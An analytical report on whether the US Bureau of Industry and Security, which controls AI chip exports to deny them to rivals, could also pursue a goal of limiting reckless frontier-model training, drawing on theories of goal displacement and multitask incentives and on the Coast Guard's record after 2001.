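# Can export-control agencies pursue AI safety? Mission and goal displacement in the control of AI chips

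## The agencies that control AI chips, and the question of their goals

Export controls are legal limits on the goods, software and technical knowledge that may leave a country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, or "the Bureau") administers the controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since 2022, the most disputed of these items have been the specialized chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The Bureau restricts them to achieve denial, which means keeping a technology from a foreign adversary, in this case mostly China. Control over chips might also serve a quite different goal, limiting reckless training. Reckless training means training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) without safeguards proportionate to its risk to the public, no matter who trains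 it or where. Whether agencies that developed around denial can also pursue this goal is partly a question about AI, but mostly one about how government organizations behave.

### Why chips, and what a license is

AI developers need compute, the processing power that trains and runs their models, and they get it mostly from a few kinds of chip. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), graphics processing units and similar advanced chips supply the speed and computing power that AI and supercomputers require. Chips are also easier to control than algorithms because they are physical objects. Inspectors can seize them, laboratories can measure their performance, and sellers know how many they shipped.

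The supply chain is narrow as well. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design leading AI chips, factories in Taiwan make many of them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines. Chris McGuire, who led research at a congressional commission on AI and national security, told The Wire China that analysts had recognized a "chokepoint" in this chain. The first Trump administration had already exploited it in 2020, when it used the foreign direct product rule to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from selling chips to China's Huawei, even though the chips had never entered the United States. Under that rule, the United States claims jurisdiction over goods made anywhere if their production involves American technology.

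This control is far from complete. Smugglers move chips through third countries, and Chinese companies rent time on chips in data centers abroad. Alan Estevez, who headed the Bureau under President Biden, told The Wire China in 2026 that smuggling probably could not supply the volume that Chinese developers need, and that remote access was the riskier gap. Estevez also said that export controls lose their effect over time, because they slow a rival only until it can make something as good.

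An export license is the government's permission for a particular export. The International Trade Administration's *Export Licenses* explains that officials grant one after reviewing the facts of the transaction, and that only a small share of American exports need one. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, every item in the United States is in principle subject to the regulations, but this does not by itself create a duty to get a license. That duty depends on five facts that the U.S. Department of Commerce has long told exporters to establish: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they are involved in. Officials may weigh an application case by case or start from a presumption of denial. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs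 on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that some lawyers regard that presumption as close to a ban.

### The law and the departments

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the president standing authority over dual-use exports, and the Commerce Department exercises that authority through the Bureau. The Act's aims, set out in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), go beyond denying exports. They include checking the spread of weapons of mass destruction, carrying out foreign policy (including on human rights), strengthening the defense industrial base, and keeping American leadership in technology. Officials are to use controls only after "full consideration" of the effect on the economy. The aims do not include protecting the American public from American technology.

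Two more terms recur below. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) counts this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An is-informed letter is a notice in which the Bureau tells one company that it needs a license for a named item, without issuing a general rule. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, the Bureau has increasingly used such letters, which are private and quick. The Bureau restricted Nvidia's H20 chip this way, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Chipmakers Confirm New US Export Licensing Approach Consistent with US-China Framework Agreement*.

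The Bureau issues the licenses, and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy review the applications. The Bureau is small for the job. *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, up from 403 in 2013, and found that the Bureau had no long-term plan for staffing a growing workload. The White House oversees all four departments and, as the history of the chip controls shows, often does more than settle their disputes.

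The controls began in 2022 and have since been both tightened and loosened. In August 2022 officials privately told Nvidia that its A100 and H100 chips now needed an export license, and on October 7 the Bureau published general controls on high-performance chips and chipmaking equipment, with a presumption of denial for China. Nvidia designed weaker versions for Chinese customers, but a year later the Bureau banned those too. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into three tiers, but the incoming Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The new administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, then approved it for sale to China in August in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026 it allowed sales of the stronger H200 to China to be approved case by case, and paired this with a 25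 percent tariff. In November 2026 the Bureau tightened controls again with a rule against remote access by Chinese companies, which also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), still reads the whole period as one of expanding control, "albeit in fits and starts."

### Two cases

Suppose that an American distributor wants to ship a few thousand H200 chips to a Chinese company that builds computers for the army. The five questions cover the relevant facts: the item is an advanced chip, the destination is a country under an American arms embargo, and the recipient supplies a foreign military. Setting up a subsidiary in another country would change little for the buyer, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing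 Items* (2026) confirms that a company with a Chinese parent needs a license for such chips wherever it is located. The difficulty for officials is finding out who the buyer really is.

Export-control agencies already police sales according to who the buyer is. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty over sales to China's National University of Defense Technology between 2015 and 2021, and paid about $213 million in penalties. In 2015 the Bureau had put the university on its Entity List, a register of foreign parties whose suppliers need licenses, for supporting supercomputing programs and related nuclear activities. The product was software rather than chips, but the offense depended on the customer, and selling the same tools to an ordinary design firm in California would not have led to a case.

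Now suppose that an American company trains a frontier model in its own data center in the United States. It skips the tests for dangerous abilities and does little to protect the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which let anyone who copies them run the model). An export-control official who asked the same five questions would find an ideal customer. The chip may be the same, but it is not leaving the country, the recipient is a lawful American business, the use is commercial, and the company has no suspicious sidelines. The danger to the public depends on what the model can do, how the company tested it, how hard the weights would be to steal, and whether managers would stop training if a test went badly. An official who is good at tracing the owners of a shell company has no particular advantage in judging any of this.

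The Bureau's own forms show how far apart the two inquiries are. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that opened the route for the H200, an applicant must certify that:

- the exports will not delay orders from customers in the United States;
- shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received;
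- the recipient screens its own customers; and
- an independent American laboratory will confirm the chips' performance before they ship.

The rule mentions AI training only in requiring the receiving facility to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips for it. It sets no conditions on how an authorized party trains its model or with what safeguards.

Export-control law also leaves a gap, because a domestic training run on domestic chips involves no shipment abroad and so is ordinarily not an export. A deemed export may occur if foreign engineers on the project receive controlled technology or source code, but a license for that would govern the engineers' access, not the safety of the run. Congress also gave the president power over certain activities of Americans, wherever they are. In the 2019 text of the U.S. Code, those activities relate to nuclear devices, missiles, chemical and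 biological weapons and a few similar matters, and do not include training an AI model. The June 2026 export order against two American AI models led to a dispute over how much officials can still do under this law.

An allied company falls in between. Chips sent from the United States to an ally are exports, and the Commerce Department may attach conditions to a license, so the Bureau could legally require safeguards that it has no obvious way to require of a company at home. In practice, it has sorted these buyers by nationality too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, introduced a license requirement for advanced chips bound for Malaysia and four other countries, but exempted companies headquartered in the United States if they file the required reports. It also requires a license when a data center anywhere will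 provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. As Morrison Foerster explains, the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the Bureau's measure of chip power. This equals roughly 570 chips at the upper limit of the range that the January rule opened to China.

For example, an American-owned data center in Malaysia with several thousand such chips would need a license to rent them to a Chinese developer for a training run. This control would not require a license if the data center rented the same chips to an American developer for the same run, with the same safeguards missing. The Bureau justifies the rule by the danger that advanced models could help to develop weapons of mass destruction and conduct cyberattacks. A carelessly guarded American model could create some of the same dangers, but the rule depends on where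 the customer has its headquarters.

The two goals do overlap. Estevez defended the AI Diffusion Rule partly because it tied large chip purchases to cyber protection, physical security and rules on remote access. These measures keep Chinese users off the chips and would also make a dangerous model harder to steal. But they do nothing about a company that is careless with its own model, which is the main problem that limits on reckless training would need to address.

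### What would become of a second goal

Three terms from the study of organizations describe what might happen if the Bureau received this second duty. Goal displacement occurs when an organization replaces its official goal with another, often a rule, a measure or a means that was meant to serve the official one. Mission creep occurs when an agency or a legal power gradually spreads to purposes beyond its original ones. Bureaucratic politics is the view that government decisions result from bargaining among departments with different interests. Mission creep could add safety to the Bureau's work, and goal displacement could then leave safety as an official goal that no longer guided what the Bureau did.

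A pessimist would predict that the Bureau would neglect the new goal. Its staff know how to investigate buyers and shipments, and there are too few of them even for that. Estevez said the Bureau had about 175 enforcement agents, which he called too few to stop smuggling. An official with a free afternoon would probably spend it on a suspicious shipment, which can end in a seizure, rather than on a safety plan whose success nobody would notice. Theories of organizations give reasons to expect this, and what the Bureau counts and rewards may make it worse.

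Careful design might prevent goal displacement. The January 2026 rule is some evidence for this, since the Bureau wrote conditions about American supply into the license form even though they have little to do with keeping chips from foreign militaries. The Bureau also brought in outside laboratories to do testing that its own staff would otherwise have to do. It could add a safety condition in a similar way, with a laboratory that tests models instead of chips. Safety would be harder to test, however, because a laboratory can compare a chip's performance with a number in a regulation, and there is no equally settled number for whether a training run is safe enough.

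Both predictions assume that the agency's own habits determine the outcome, but recent events give good reason to doubt this. The November 2026 rule was issued in the Bureau's name, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier said that the government used the H20 restriction as a bargaining tool in trade talks with Beijing, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). In April of that year, officials had justified the restriction to Nvidia by citing the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. Asked whether the Bureau was struggling to do its job, Estevez replied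 that it has to follow the administration's guidance. If political leaders can write, trade away and revive chip controls, they could presumably order the Bureau to pursue safety, and a later president could just as easily order it to stop.

Finally, the question may rest on a false premise, because denial may not be the Bureau's overriding goal. Its mission statement lists economic objectives beside national security and foreign policy, and adds promoting American technology leadership. In 2023 the Republican-led House Foreign Affairs Committee accused it of too often putting the commercial interests of individual companies before security. A former official told The Wire China that the Commerce Department proposed that same year to let Nvidia sell China a chip basically equivalent to one the government was about to ban, but the White House and the other three departments overruled it. Such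 an agency already has two goals in tension, and safety would be a third. Safety might then compete most with the wish to sell American chips, which weighs most heavily in the cases at issue, where the customer is American or allied.

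## Why agencies serve some goals and neglect others

Organizations often end up doing something other than what their founders intended. Some scholars blame the people in charge, while others blame the rules, outside allies, the staff's idea of their job, or the rewards that superiors hand out. The distinction matters for the Bureau because a reform that addresses one cause may do nothing about another.

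### Means that become ends

Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, gave one of the earliest explanations in *Political Parties* (1911). It focused mainly on the German Social Democratic Party, which Michels had belonged to from 1902 to 1907 and which Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) describes as the first socialist party with a million members. Michels thought the party could not practice internally the democracy it demanded for the whole country, and the excerpts in his *Oligarchy* (1966) explain why. Thousands of members cannot settle every question in a meeting, so they elect delegates. The delegates' work grows complicated and requires some knowledge of law and skill in speaking and writing, so the party trains specialists. Of the 141 students at its Berlin school in 1910–11, 101 already had posts in the movement or got one as soon as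 they finished. The specialists then stay in office for years while the members receive summary reports, and control from below becomes "purely fictitious."

This argument is about who rules, but elsewhere in the book Michels applied it to goals. He argued that officials who earn their living from an organization come to protect it for its own sake, so a party founded to overthrow the state grows cautious for fear that the state will dissolve it. Michels called the rule of the few a law, which is too strong, and Jacobin accepts only that professional staff tend to dominate large parties. The argument from survival has limited force for the Bureau, since Congress is unlikely to abolish it whatever it does about AI safety. But officials may well be wary of a duty that brings lawsuits and blame, as stopping a domestic training run probably would.

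In a 1940 essay, reprinted in his *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), the American sociologist Robert Merton explained how officials can lose sight of their agency's goals, without assuming that they act out of self-interest. An office that handles thousands of cases must be reliable, so it needs officials who follow rules closely, and it rewards them with pensions and promotion by seniority. Their attachment to the rules grows stronger than the work requires, and in time they value the rules for their own sake. They then apply the rules even to cases that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. Merton called this the displacement of goals. His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because he had not lived in the United States for five continuous years, even though he had been away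 in Antarctica with the American expedition.

Merton also borrowed the term "trained incapacity" from the economist Thorstein Veblen, for skills that worked in the past but mislead people under new conditions. An example would be an official who put the five licensing questions to a reckless American developer and was satisfied with the answers. Merton's evidence is anecdotal and does not show how common the problem is. His account also does not fit the chip controls very well, because officials can hardly come to revere a rule like the AI Diffusion Rule, which lasted four months. The more general habit of asking who the buyer is could become fixed, though.

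Philip Selznick, another sociologist, looked for the cause outside the organization. His *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) studies the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region. Local interests could have obstructed the Authority, so its leaders handed much of the farm program to the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that an organization brings outsiders into its decisions to head off a threat. The arrangement protected the Authority but also changed its policies. Its agricultural staff sided with these allies against other federal agencies that served poorer farmers, and the Authority retreated from a plan to keep wide strips of land around its reservoirs in public ownership.

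*TVA and the Grass Roots* studied one organization, but *Desperately Seeking Selznick* later supported it with five years of performance data from 500 organizations, finding that outside partners can lead an organization to favor its more advantaged clients. Looking back after half a century, Selznick (2015) still warned in *On Sustaining Research Agendas* that co-optation can compromise too many of an organization's goals. A safety program at the Bureau would face this risk because AI developers know the most about their own models and employ many of the people who can test them. The safety requirements could drift toward whatever the companies already do, even without bribery.

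Goal succession occurs when an organization achieves its goal, or the goal loses its point, and the organization openly adopts a new one. *The Volunteers* (1957), by David Sills, describes the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which President Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio. By 1955 Jonas Salk had a working vaccine, paid for by the Foundation, and the Foundation's thousands of local chapters had lost their main reason to exist. Sills expected the Foundation to find another cause, and in 1958 it turned to birth defects. Denial is unlikely to end this way, because if export controls only slow a rival down, as Estevez said, the Bureau will never be able to declare the job done.

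### What staff take to be their job

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson started with what ordinary staff do all day. Official goals are often a poor guide to this. *Extending goal ambiguity research in government* (Rainey and Jung, 2014) reports that scholars almost unanimously see the goals of public organizations as more numerous, conflicting and vague than those of businesses, though few have measured this. According to Wilson, staff work out what to do from the situations they face, their professional training, their earlier jobs and their colleagues' expectations. This becomes their main task (Wilson's "critical task"), the daily work that they see as their real job.

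One of Wilson's cases resembles the problem of a second goal. Congress told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to protect both the safety and the health of workers. Nobody had decided that health mattered less, but the agency leaned toward safety, partly because an inspector can see a missing guardrail, while cancer caused by a chemical may not appear for twenty years.

Wilson says an agency has a sense of mission when its staff and managers agree on its main task and approve of it. People who believe in their work need less supervision, but the agency's other duties get less money and attention, and ambitious people avoid them. Wilson also suggests that agencies do not always want more power. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, long kept the FBI out of narcotics work because he feared it would corrupt his agents. If this is typical, mission creep at the Bureau of Industry and Security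 would more likely come from politicians who want quick action than from ambitious officials.

Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon and at the National Security Council, treated national policy as the product of contests among organizations in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974). He wrote that each organization has an "organizational essence", the dominant group's view of what its missions and capabilities should be. The dominant group in the Air Force had risen by flying combat aircraft, and it was less enthusiastic about missiles and transporting the Army's soldiers. Halperin argued that an organization fights for duties that belong to its essence, is indifferent to the rest, and tries to get rid of any that drain money or people from the core. It may still accept an unwelcome duty to keep a rival from getting it. A department could therefore campaign for authority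 over AI safety without much interest in using it.

Both accounts are easy to fit to any outcome after the fact, by placing the duties an agency neglects outside its mission or essence and the duties it performs well inside. To avoid this circular reasoning, an analyst has to identify the agency's main task beforehand, by looking at whom it hires and promotes, how it trains them, and where it sends them when it is short of staff. The Bureau may not have a single main task, since its licensing officers and enforcement agents do quite different work.

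### Four outcomes that are easily confused

The texts above describe several distinct problems, each of which would look different at the Bureau, though people often use "goal displacement" for anything that goes wrong with an agency's purposes.

| Outcome | What happens to the goals | What it might look like at the Bureau |
|---|---|---|
| Goal displacement | A rule, measure or means replaces the goal it was meant to serve | Officials collect signed safety certificates and stop asking whether training runs are safe |
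| Neglect of a second goal | The goal stays on the books but gets little work | Chip investigations continue as before, while a safety office has few staff and no cases |
| Goal succession | The old goal is achieved or loses its point, and a new one openly takes its place | Denial no longer matters, and the Bureau becomes a domestic AI regulator |
| Mission creep | An agency or legal power spreads to new purposes while keeping the old ones | Officials use export orders to deal with dangers that have little to do with exports |

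Evidence for one outcome is not evidence for the others. An agency that neglects its second goal may be serving its main one extremely well, unlike Merton's rigid official, who serves the main goal badly. An agency can also experience more than one outcome. An emergency could push the Bureau into safety work, which would be mission creep, and a year later that work could lack staff, which would be neglect. Neglect is probably a more serious worry for the Bureau than displacement in Merton's sense, because a shortage of time is enough to cause it, even without rigid officials or a bad rule.

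### The multitask problem

Economists reached a similar conclusion by studying pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why employers rarely tie pay to results, even when they can measure results well. One example was a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover.

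In the model, an employee divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees only signals, each of which reflects effort plus a random error, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of a signal. Effort has a personal cost C to the employee, who also dislikes risk and so wants compensation when pay depends on a noisy signal. Given the rates, the employee works on each task until the personal cost of one more unit of effort equals the extra pay it brings. The employer anticipates this and sets the rates to maximize the joint surplus. With one signal, this surplus is B − C − ½rα²σ², where B is the value of the work, r is the employee's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the measurement error.

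Now suppose that there are two tasks and only the first leaves a signal. As long as the employee does some of both, the best rate for the first is:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly extra effort on a task gets harder as the employee does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much effort on one task makes extra effort on the other harder. If the tasks compete for the employee's time, C₁₂ is positive and the numerator shrinks. In a hypothetical case where B₁ = 10, B₂ = 8, C₁₂/C₂₂ = ½ and the signal is perfectly accurate, each extra unit of effort on the first task draws half a unit, worth 4, away from the second, so the employer should pay only 6 for work worth 10. If the tasks make each other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should pay more than 10.

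In the extreme case, a worker finds effort equally burdensome whichever task it goes to. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a contractor remodeling a house. The owner can check whether the work is on time but cannot measure care, and a job done without care is worth nothing. The contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and is willing to divide it as the owner asks. With any bonus for punctuality, the contractor would put all their effort into punctuality and the job would be worthless, while with a penalty for punctuality they would put no effort into it. The owner therefore does best to pay a flat fee, even if the contractor does not mind risk and punctuality can be measured perfectly.

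In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a fixed salary works best when an important duty is hard to measure, and most civil servants earn one. But they are still drawn away from that duty when something other than pay strongly rewards a measured one, such as a budget hearing about seizures or a promotion for whoever closes the biggest case. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought their model best suited piece rates and commissions, so applying it to praise and promotion stretches it, though the direction of the effect does not depend on the reward being money.

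In an invented example, not taken from Holmstrom and Milgrom, an office divides 100 staff hours between chip investigations (t₁) and safety reviews (t₂). Its total reward is a√t₁ + b√t₂, where a and b are the credit that superiors give for each duty. The square roots mean that each further hour on a duty adds less reward than the one before. The office does best when the last hour on each duty adds the same reward, that is, when a/(2√t₁) = b/(2√t₂), so t₁/t₂ = (a/b)².

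With a = 3 and b = 1, the office spends 90 hours on investigations and 10 on safety. If superiors double the credit for safety, so that b = 2, the split becomes about 69 to 31. If they then set a demanding target for seizures, which raises a from 3 to 6, the split returns to 90 to 10, and safety loses two thirds of its hours even though the reward for it has not fallen. Hiring does not change the proportions, since an office with 200 hours and the original rewards would divide them 180 to 20. The square roots also overstate what a few hours of safety work can achieve, because they make the first hours the most productive. If a credible review of one training run took 25 hours, the ten hours might achieve nothing.

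Some evidence suggests that public organizations respond to what their superiors count. In *Goal displacement*, Bohte and Meier (2000) note that outputs, such as inspections carried out, are easier to count than outcomes, such as a cleaner environment. Agencies judged by outputs have a reason to produce more of them whether or not this improves outcomes, and sometimes to manipulate the count, which Bohte and Meier call organizational cheating. They studied school districts in Texas, which the state judged by pass rates on standardized exams. A district could raise its rate by exempting certain students, presumably the weaker ones. Bohte and Meier treated liberal use of exemptions as cheating and found more of it in districts where resources were scarce and the demands of the task were extreme.

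These are associations, and a district with many struggling students may also have more legitimate reasons to exempt some of them. The finding is still worrying for the Bureau, which has few staff for a very large task. The University of Kansas's *Study sheds light on how, why middle managers can coerce employees into deceptive practices* (2017) describes a similar case at a company where senior managers watched the performance numbers and never checked the behavior behind them. Middle managers got their subordinates to produce the "right" numbers by unethical means, and most of the employees went along, although many objected.

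Both studies are about goal displacement, because the organizations distorted the measure of their main goal. Neither shows that organizations neglect a second goal when superiors measure the first. The studies do suggest that if safety had its own measure, as the illustration might seem to recommend, people could pursue the number instead of safety.

### When an agency neglects one of its goals

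In *Too Many Things to Do*, the legal scholar Eric Biber (2009) applied the multitask model to American agencies. He points out that nearly all of them have several goals. The Food and Drug Administration must approve drugs quickly and keep unsafe ones off the market, and the National Park Service must protect Yosemite and let millions of people drive there. Having two goals is therefore not enough to cause neglect. Biber argues that neglect is most likely when work on the secondary goal interferes with the primary one and outsiders cannot easily measure the secondary goal. His main case is the Forest Service, which some observers have said favored timber over its other goals.

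On this account, an agency can neglect a goal even if its staff are diligent, sincerely want both goals, and have not been captured by industry. Congress cannot be certain what the staff want, so it judges them by what it can see, and they gain by doing more of the visible work. Biber doubts that agencies will often solve this problem by inventing a better measure. Some things are technically hard to measure, such as the condition of a rare species that hides from people, and other goals involve value judgments on which no measure could be objective. An agency also tends to recruit people who care about its traditional mission, and they may not be eager to develop a measure that reveals their neglect of other goals.

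For chips, Biber's conditions suggest that the Bureau would check the security of model weights tolerably well but neglect to judge whether developers had tested their models adequately. Weight security also serves denial, and inspectors could check much of it during the same visit to a data center. Judging a developer's testing would take staff time away from investigations and require different experts, and its success would consist of accidents that did not happen. A strict finding might also hold back an American company that the same department is supposed to promote.

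Holmstrom and Milgrom's results on job design support giving easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, which suggests that goals that are hard to measure belong in a separate agency. Carrigan (2017), in *Clarity or collaboration*, disagrees in part. His formal model confirms that competing missions make an agency's priorities ambiguous and harm its performance. But it can still be better to keep the missions together, because the work behind them may need coordination, and coordination matters most in the situations where ambiguity does the most damage. This applies to chips to some extent, since the Bureau knows a good deal about who has bought large numbers of them and a separate safety agency would have to get this information from it.

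### Whether elected leaders can redirect an agency

An agency's habits and rewards do not decide everything it does, because it works for elected leaders who can tell it to do something else. The history of the chip controls shows that they have the means to do so. According to Biber, Congress can hold hearings and change an agency's budget or jurisdiction, and the president can block its plans and dismiss its political appointees.

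An agency that seems to neglect a goal may be doing what politicians want. Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail?* examines three agencies that had conflicting duties and took the blame for disasters. One was the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling at the time of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. It both regulated drilling and collected revenue from it, and politicians blamed this combination and broke the agency up. Carrigan gives more weight to the politicians' own wish for more drilling. If that is right, separating the duties would not have helped much. Similarly, if a president wants to sell chips and win a race with China, the Bureau's neglect of safety would not show that the Bureau itself is at fault.

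This objection is correct about single decisions. A president who wants a letter sent, a rule withdrawn or a company exempted can have it done within days, whatever the staff think. The objection is much weaker for work that has to continue for years. Wilson distinguished agencies by whether their superiors can observe what the staff do and what results from it, and political control is easiest where they can observe both. Superiors can easily see a published rule, but they cannot easily tell whether a reviewer read a safety plan closely or whether a close reading prevented an accident. Leaders also have little time, and Biber notes that they delegate to save it. Merton adds that officials who feel slighted can withhold information from a new superior or supply more documents than anyone could read.

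The Bureau answers to the president, several congressional committees and, in practice, other departments, and they want different things from it. Biber treats Congress as an agency's single master, but admits that this is a simplification. House Republicans have blamed Bureau officials for lax controls, and a Republican administration has since used the controls as a bargaining tool. An official who has seen both may reasonably conclude that no instruction lasts, and go back to the work that all of these leaders recognize.

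### What later cases can test

The theories would be of little use if they fitted every outcome. They lead to several expectations that could turn out to be wrong:

1. When an agency receives a second duty that competes for the same staff and has no accepted measure, the duty should lose people and money, above all when pressure on the main task rises. A second duty that kept its share through a crisis in the main one would count against Biber.
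2. Duties that use the same skills and visits as the main task should survive much better. For chips, this means that security requirements for data centers should last longer than requirements to test models. If both fare equally well or badly, competition for staff time is not the explanation.
3. An order from the top should quickly produce letters, rules and announcements, but much less change in hiring, training and daily work a year later. If the staff's work changes durably as well, the objection about elected leaders is stronger than the theories of Wilson and Halperin allow.
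4. What the Bureau neglects should depend on what its superiors actually count. If they reward denial, safety would compete with investigations, and if they reward fast licensing or chip sales, it would compete with those. The theories do not say which of these the Bureau's superiors reward, so somebody has to look.
5. Once an agency reduces safety to something countable, such as a certificate or a completed test, officials and companies should begin to manage the count. Bohte and Meier's results suggest that this will be worst where staff are few and the task is large.
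6. Where an agency relies on companies for its technical knowledge, its requirements should move toward what the largest of them already do. Rules that repeatedly imposed real costs on those companies would be evidence against Selznick's explanation.
7. Legal powers should spread to new purposes faster than expertise does. In an emergency, officials will probably reach for whatever authority is at hand, even if the agency that holds it has nobody who can judge the danger.

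## What happened when security agencies were given a second goal

Several American agencies have had to combine security work with a different kind of goal, and their records allow a rough test of these expectations. The Coast Guard and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) brought civilian duties with them when they joined the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003. The Atomic Energy Commission built nuclear weapons while it also promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. In all three, the civilian or safety goal became a lower priority, or Congress moved it elsewhere. Such goals did better at the Army Corps of Engineers, which after 1970 had to consider the environment, and in the Navy's reactor program, which treated safety as part of making a submarine work.

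### The Coast Guard after September 11

Before 2001 the Coast Guard had no single main task. Its crews rescued boaters, maintained buoys, policed fisheries, inspected ships and chased drug smugglers. *Running Aground* (Cuéllar 2007) reports that civilian missions took 62 percent of its operating hours in the two years before the September 11 attacks. Guarding ports against terrorists, until then a minor duty, became its largest almost immediately after the attacks. The Coast Guard thus had a security goal added to its established safety work, the reverse of the Bureau's case.

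The Coast Guard measures effort in resource hours, the time that its ships, boats and aircraft spend on each mission. GAO's *Coast Guard Programs* (2004) compares average yearly hours just before the attacks with hours in fiscal year 2003, and the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Annual Review of the United States Coast Guard's Mission Performance (FY 2011)* (2012) gives later figures.

| Mission | Hours a year before the attacks | 2003 | 2011 | Change by 2011 |
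|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port and coastal security | 19,291 | 254,640 | 155,969 | 8 times as many |
| Defense readiness | about 6,000 | nearly 40,000 | 41,424 | 7 times as many |
| Migrant interdiction | 29,642 | 53,559 | 72,213 | +144% |
| Drug interdiction | 122,694 | 69,268 | 73,401 | −40% |
| Search and rescue | 82,689 | 64,383 | 55,934 | −32% |
| Buoys and other aids to navigation | 112,148 | 110,456 | 98,819 | −12% |
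| Ice operations | 11,935 | 17,217 | 10,747 | −10% |
| Domestic fisheries | 91,255 | 67,576 | 93,616 | +3% |

By 2003 the agency's budget had risen by 32 percent after inflation, its staff by 9 percent and its total operating hours by about 207,000. But port security alone took an extra 235,000 hours, so fewer hours were left for other missions. Rescue and fisheries both lost hours, as the theories would predict. Drug interdiction lost more than either, even though the Homeland Security Act classes it as a security mission, so a mission's connection to the emergency seems to have mattered more than its official classification.

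Coast Guard hours on the four civilian missions with figures for both periods fell 13 percent, from 298,027 before the attacks to 259,116 in 2011. In the 2012 review, total non-security hours were about 10 percent above their old level, but that total includes marine safety and environmental protection, which the baseline leaves out. The Coast Guard did not report hours for those two missions before 2005, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Annual Review of Mission Performance* (2008). Without them, the civilian share of all hours fell from 62 percent to about 42 percent.

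Spending fewer hours on a mission did not clearly worsen its results. The Coast Guard saved 84.2 percent of mariners in distress in 2001 and 87.7 percent in 2003, even though it spent far less time on rescue in 2003. Officials suggested to GAO that fewer people had gone boating and called for help, and that boats already out on security patrol were sometimes closer to an accident. They had little data to support this, and GAO concluded that the Coast Guard could not clearly explain why its results had held up. In 2011 the Coast Guard met 9 of its 12 civilian targets and only 5 of its 11 security targets, which is fair evidence against the charge that it neglected its civilian missions.

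Some of these measures are weak, though. The count of foreign boats fishing illegally in American waters includes only the boats that somebody sees. Recorded incursions in the central and western Pacific fell from 89 to 15 in a year when the Coast Guard had sent some of its ships and aircraft elsewhere, but officials doubted that their absence explained the drop, since most reports came from other sources. In 2004 the Coast Guard began to count cocaine that smugglers threw overboard as well as cocaine that it seized. This change was reasonable, but the target fell from 20.7 to 15 percent in the same year, and the Coast Guard met it after missing its target three years in a row.

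The evidence is thinnest for marine safety inspection, the work that most resembles a review of an AI developer. Inspectors visit ships to prevent accidents, mostly without a vessel or aircraft of their own, so the early records of vessel and aircraft hours do not show how much they did. After the attacks, the Coast Guard let local units skip lower-priority boardings, inspect some vessels less often and leave small spills to state and local agencies where possible. GAO saw no harm from this by early 2004 but worried about the future. According to Cuéllar, spending on environmental protection dropped from over $250 million a year in 2001 to under $150 million in 2005. The official rate of oil and chemical spills still fell every year through 2006, but it was a five-year average, which would be slow to show any worsening, and it included only spills that the Coast Guard investigated.

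Port security poses a problem for the multitask model, in which effort moves to the duty that superiors can measure. The Coast Guard added far more hours to port security than to any other duty, yet had no performance measure for it until 2005. A defender of the model could reply that politicians can see a patrol boat in a harbor, even if they cannot tell whether it has prevented an attack. This is probably right, but it stretches "measured" to mean little more than "visible to influential people." The episode is mildly encouraging for AI safety because it suggests that a goal can attract resources without an accepted measure if politicians are frightened enough. But they may get visible activity, like the patrols, without learning whether it makes anyone safer.

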